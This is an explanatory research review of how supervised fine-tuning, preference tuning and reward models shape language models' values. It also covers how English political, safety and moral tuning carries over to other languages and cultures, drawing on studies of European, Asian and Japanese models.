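Developers usually tune a model in at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from comparisons in which one answer is preferred to another. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' values through both stages and found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets them. Preference tuning on widely used datasets then changed them little or not at all, because the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When the researchers made the values in the two differ more, preference tuning could override what the model had learned earlier.

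If this holds for moral foundations, the usual explanation overstates the role of raters who prefer harmless answers. At least with ordinary preference data, the people or models that wrote the example answers may matter more. Data that companies create specifically for safety might contain larger differences in values, so it could have a stronger effect.

Tuning can also exaggerate a modest imbalance in the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three untuned models on answers to American survey questions. They mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%. They measured the result with an agreement score:

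agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

For example, if 70% of the training examples reflect Democratic opinion and the model's agreement score for Democrats is 0.85, tuning has amplified the imbalance by 0.15. All three models amplified imbalances on questions that the training had covered, but the effect mostly disappeared when they reasoned before answering. So a slight preference for care in the tuning data could become a strong one when a model answers questionnaire items with a number and no reasoning, although the researchers didn't test moral foundations.

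Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on another model's outputs picked up these preferences, even when the outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. This makes it more plausible that Chinese companies' models got some of their values from American models.

Pretraining and tuning are also harder to separate than the formula above suggests. Many developers tune with a reward model, which scores answers and is itself built from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in their values even when researchers control the source and amount of preference data. Comparing a language model before and after tuning would attribute the whole shift in its values to tuning, although part of it came from the reward model's pretraining.

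### English political tuning in five languages

Weeber and colleagues tested directly whether opinions learned from English data spread to other languages. They asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The statements came from European voting advice applications, which help voters find the party closest to their views. To exclude models whose answers depended on the wording, the researchers used paraphrases, negations and several prompt templates. Six models passed at least half of these tests on average.

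Before any political tuning, the six models were mostly left-leaning, and their overall stance in the other languages did not differ significantly from their stance in English. Answers did differ on a few single issues. For instance, answers in German, Spanish and Italian favored environmental protection more than answers in English did. But the models didn't reproduce the differences of opinion that surveys find between European countries.

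Weeber and colleagues then tuned two of the models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to be more left-wing or more right-wing. They used 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos originally written in English in seven countries, including the United States, Ireland and South Africa. Each statement appeared with both orders of the answer options, giving 20,000 examples. They trained the left-wing versions to prefer answers that agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and the right-wing versions to prefer the opposite answers.

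Tuning shifted the models' opinions in all five languages. The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, because the models had started on the left. The researchers plot the shifts for each language and issue but don't list their sizes. They also test whether the languages differ after tuning, and find no significant differences for Phi-3.5. For Llama 3.1, right-wing tuning left a significant difference between languages on the welfare state and a smaller one on financial policy. When the models wrote short opinion pieces instead of choosing an answer, the left-wing versions were again the most left-leaning and the right-wing versions the least.

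However, some issues had only 16 to 25 relevant statements, so the tests could have missed moderate differences between languages. English tuning also seems to have made the models less reliable in other languages:

| Language | Valid answers before political tuning | Valid answers after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| German | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 90.7% |
| Spanish | 97.8% | 87.0% |
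| French | 98.1% | 86.5% |

The figures before tuning cover all six reliable models, while the figures after tuning cover the four tuned versions of two models, so the choice of models may explain part of the drop. The tuned models may also have answered in English or refused to answer more often.

The experiment shows that preference tuning in English can shift the opinions models express in other languages without any data in those languages, which the claim about safety tuning requires. But all the models had already been through ordinary instruction tuning, so the "unaligned" versions were not purely pretrained models. The experiment also can't show whether English tuning erases differences between languages or shifts each language by the same amount, because the languages hardly differed before the preference tuning.

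Weeber and colleagues studied only political opinions in five Western European languages with plenty of training text, and they caution that results might differ for Chinese or Arabic. In an earlier experiment they describe, researchers trained multilingual models on text in Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian, and the models' cultural values changed by different amounts across twelve test languages. However, these differences did not divide Western from non-Western languages.

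### How far English safety training reaches

Research on harmful requests gives a mixed picture of how well safety training crosses languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026) identified parts of models that respond to safety in several languages. Training only these parts on English data improved safety in other languages, including some that the researchers had not used to find those parts. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, found something similar for 12 Chinese social values. They calculated directions for these values inside models, and directions from one language could also change answers in another.

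But the connection seems weaker in languages with less training text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models' internal representations of harmful requests in these languages had little in common with the English representations that safety training had shaped. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety tuning in English, Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese. In most of the other five languages, tuning reduced the usefulness of answers more than it did in English, and it often provided less protection too.

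These studies cover dangerous or seemingly dangerous requests, so they don't show how safety tuning affects loyalty or purity scores. They do suggest a way to separate the two main explanations, because English-heavy pretraining should affect languages with little training text the most, while English safety tuning may affect them the least. GPT-4o-mini's small care-binding gap in Farsi could reflect weak transfer of safety tuning or just random answers.

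Tuning in other languages doesn't necessarily add local values either. *MPO* (2025) presents a method that makes a model's preference for safe answers in other languages match that in its dominant language. The paper justifies this by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, and it leaves differences in cultural values to future work. A company could use this method to tune a model in ten languages while taking the safety standard entirely from English.

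### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, predicted different results depending on whether models get their values from pretraining or tuning. Because Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, models that get their values from pretraining text should answer like Danes in Danish and like the Dutch in Dutch. Models that get their values from tuning, which is mostly in English, should lean toward Americans in both languages.

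The researchers asked the models to imagine surveying random people about topics such as abortion and to write down the answers, rather than give their own opinions. The prompts didn't name a country. Another model labeled each answer as for or against, so the researchers could compare the share in favor of each topic with the shares in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o.

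Neither prediction held in all languages. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The Dutch results support the tuning explanation, while the Portuguese results support the pretraining one, perhaps because Brazil and Portugal together supply much more text. When answering in English, all six models also leaned toward the United States over other English-speaking countries.

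If a model leaned toward Americans when answering in Dutch, that would not prove that English tuning was responsible, since a model trained on little Dutch text may rely on what it learned from English. The three Gemma models provide some evidence for this explanation. Developers tuned all three mainly on English data, but the larger models leaned less toward the United States in Dutch. Something other than the tuning language must explain that difference, such as the larger models' better command of Dutch.

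The results are also noisy. The correlation between models' and people's values was never much above 0.4, and models often gave different answers when Rystrøm and colleagues asked about the same topic in different words. A model's consistency predicted its agreement with local values better than its language ability did. Some of the differences between Danish and Dutch may therefore have nothing to do with either explanation.

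### Moral training in Korean, Hindi and Chinese

In an experiment with moral dilemmas, tuned values did not spread most easily between the languages of similar cultures. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model separately on data in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, and tested each version in all six languages. In the table, one point is one hundredth of the F1 scale.

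| Training language | Test language | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | Korean | +9.8 points |
| Korean | Hindi | +2.1 points |
| Hindi | Korean | +2.1 points |
| Chinese | Korean | +0.8 points |
| Korean | Chinese | −0.4 points |

Lee and colleagues conclude that similarity between languages, not between cultures, makes training in one language help in another. Training transferred between Korean and Hindi, which both put the verb at the end of the sentence but come from quite different cultures. It also transferred among English, Spanish and Malay, which share an alphabet and a basic word order. It barely transferred between Chinese and Korean, although China and Korea share a Confucian tradition.

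The task probably explains much of this. Each dilemma describes a character's values, and the model has to decide whether that character would find an action acceptable. In one, a fire chief has taken wood from trees that his firefighters cut down, and the character believes both in strict ethics for public servants and in forgiving honest mistakes. The correct answer on whether to punish the chief is "ambiguous", and Korean and Indian readers should both be able to work that out.

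Training on such cases mainly teaches a model to reason carefully in a language, so it makes sense that grammar and script matter more than shared traditions. Before training, forcing the model to reason in the user's language lowered its average score by about two points, which also suggests that its language skills were limiting its performance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether respect for authority would spread from Chinese to Korean. With one small model and six languages, a difference between 2.1 and 0.8 points is also weak evidence about grammar.

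### Japanese models and English preferences

*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024), an early study of Japanese models, comes closer to examining whose values tuning teaches. It used two collections of short sentences labeled as morally wrong or not, one by Japanese annotators and the other by annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai translated each collection into the other language and trained models on all four versions.

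In a separate experiment, Jinnai tuned a Japanese model called CALM2 on general preferences that came mostly from outside Japan. The prompts were English questions from real users, translated into Japanese. CALM2 wrote two answers to each, and a reward model chose the better one. About 40% of the reward model's training data was in English, 40% in Spanish and only 0.4% in Japanese. The table shows how often CALM2 agreed with the annotators after this tuning.

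| What CALM2 learned from | Japanese moral test | English moral test |
|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 55.6% | 75.4% |
| General preferences, mostly English and Spanish | 72.1% | 61.2% |
| Japanese judgments in Japanese | 78.4% | 46.6% |
| Japanese judgments in English | 67.7% | 76.7% |
| English speakers' judgments in Japanese | 49.1% | 77.5% |
| English speakers' judgments in English | 53.4% | 78.3% |

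The general preferences brought CALM2 closer to Japanese judgments and further from English speakers' judgments, the opposite of what we would expect if foreign feedback replaced local values. (The paper's conclusion states that accuracy improved on both tests, but its results contradict this.) Still, the change may have little to do with values. CALM2 started only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test, and its general performance in Japanese also improved, so it may have become better at following the instructions. Jinnai suggests that the English score fell because tuning on Japanese text made the model's English worse.

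The four versions of the moral data are more informative because they separate the language from the people who made the judgments. On the Japanese test, CALM2 did much better after training on Japanese judgments in English than after training on English speakers' judgments in Japanese. Two other Japanese models also did better with the Japanese judgments, though one by less than a percentage point.

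"English safety tuning" usually means feedback in English, largely from people in English-speaking countries. These results suggest that who gives the feedback matters more than its language. If so, translating American feedback into Arabic would do little to teach a model Arab values, while Egyptians' judgments might still be useful in English. But the English test results don't show the same pattern. One model did best on that test after training on Japanese judgments in Japanese, and another got fewer than half of the answers right in every version.

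### Whether local tuning restores local values

Training on local judgments can make a model agree more with local people. All three of Jinnai's models were most accurate on the Japanese test after training on Japanese judgments in Japanese. But this test is fairly easy, because its sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes CultureLLM, a similar approach that trained models for nine cultures on examples based on 50 World Values Survey items. These models outperformed GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro by about 8% to 9%.

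A model can also learn from everyday behavior instead of survey answers. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B simulate conversations set in different cultures, such as one between a mentor and a student in China. They trained seven smaller models on the conversations and descriptions of what the speakers intended. These models then answered 44 World Values Survey questions as respondents from Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico.

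The researchers compared the models' answers with people's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they become more different. Averaged over the five countries, the divergence fell for six of the seven models. It fell from 0.60 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.482 to 0.488.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence fell by 0.18 for Germany, 0.08 each for Britain and Mexico, 0.07 for Japan and 0.05 for China. If the training had restored non-Western values that earlier tuning suppressed, China and Japan should have gained the most. The model may mostly have become better at imitating survey respondents. Its picture of Chinese life also came from an American model, so it could have learned that model's stereotypes. Because the prompts described each respondent, the improvement doesn't show that the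 model's default answers to Chinese users changed.

None of these projects measured loyalty, authority and purity separately, so it is unknown whether local tuning restores a local emphasis on them. Researchers could find out by adapting Jinnai's design to the MFQ-2. They would tune four copies of one untuned model on moral judgments from Egyptians or Americans, in Arabic or English, with one copy for each combination. They would then compare each copy's care-binding gap in both languages with the gap before tuning. If the gap depends on the language of the feedback, the two copies tuned in English should have similar gaps, but if it depends on who gave the feedback, the two copies tuned on Egyptians' judgments should have similar gaps.
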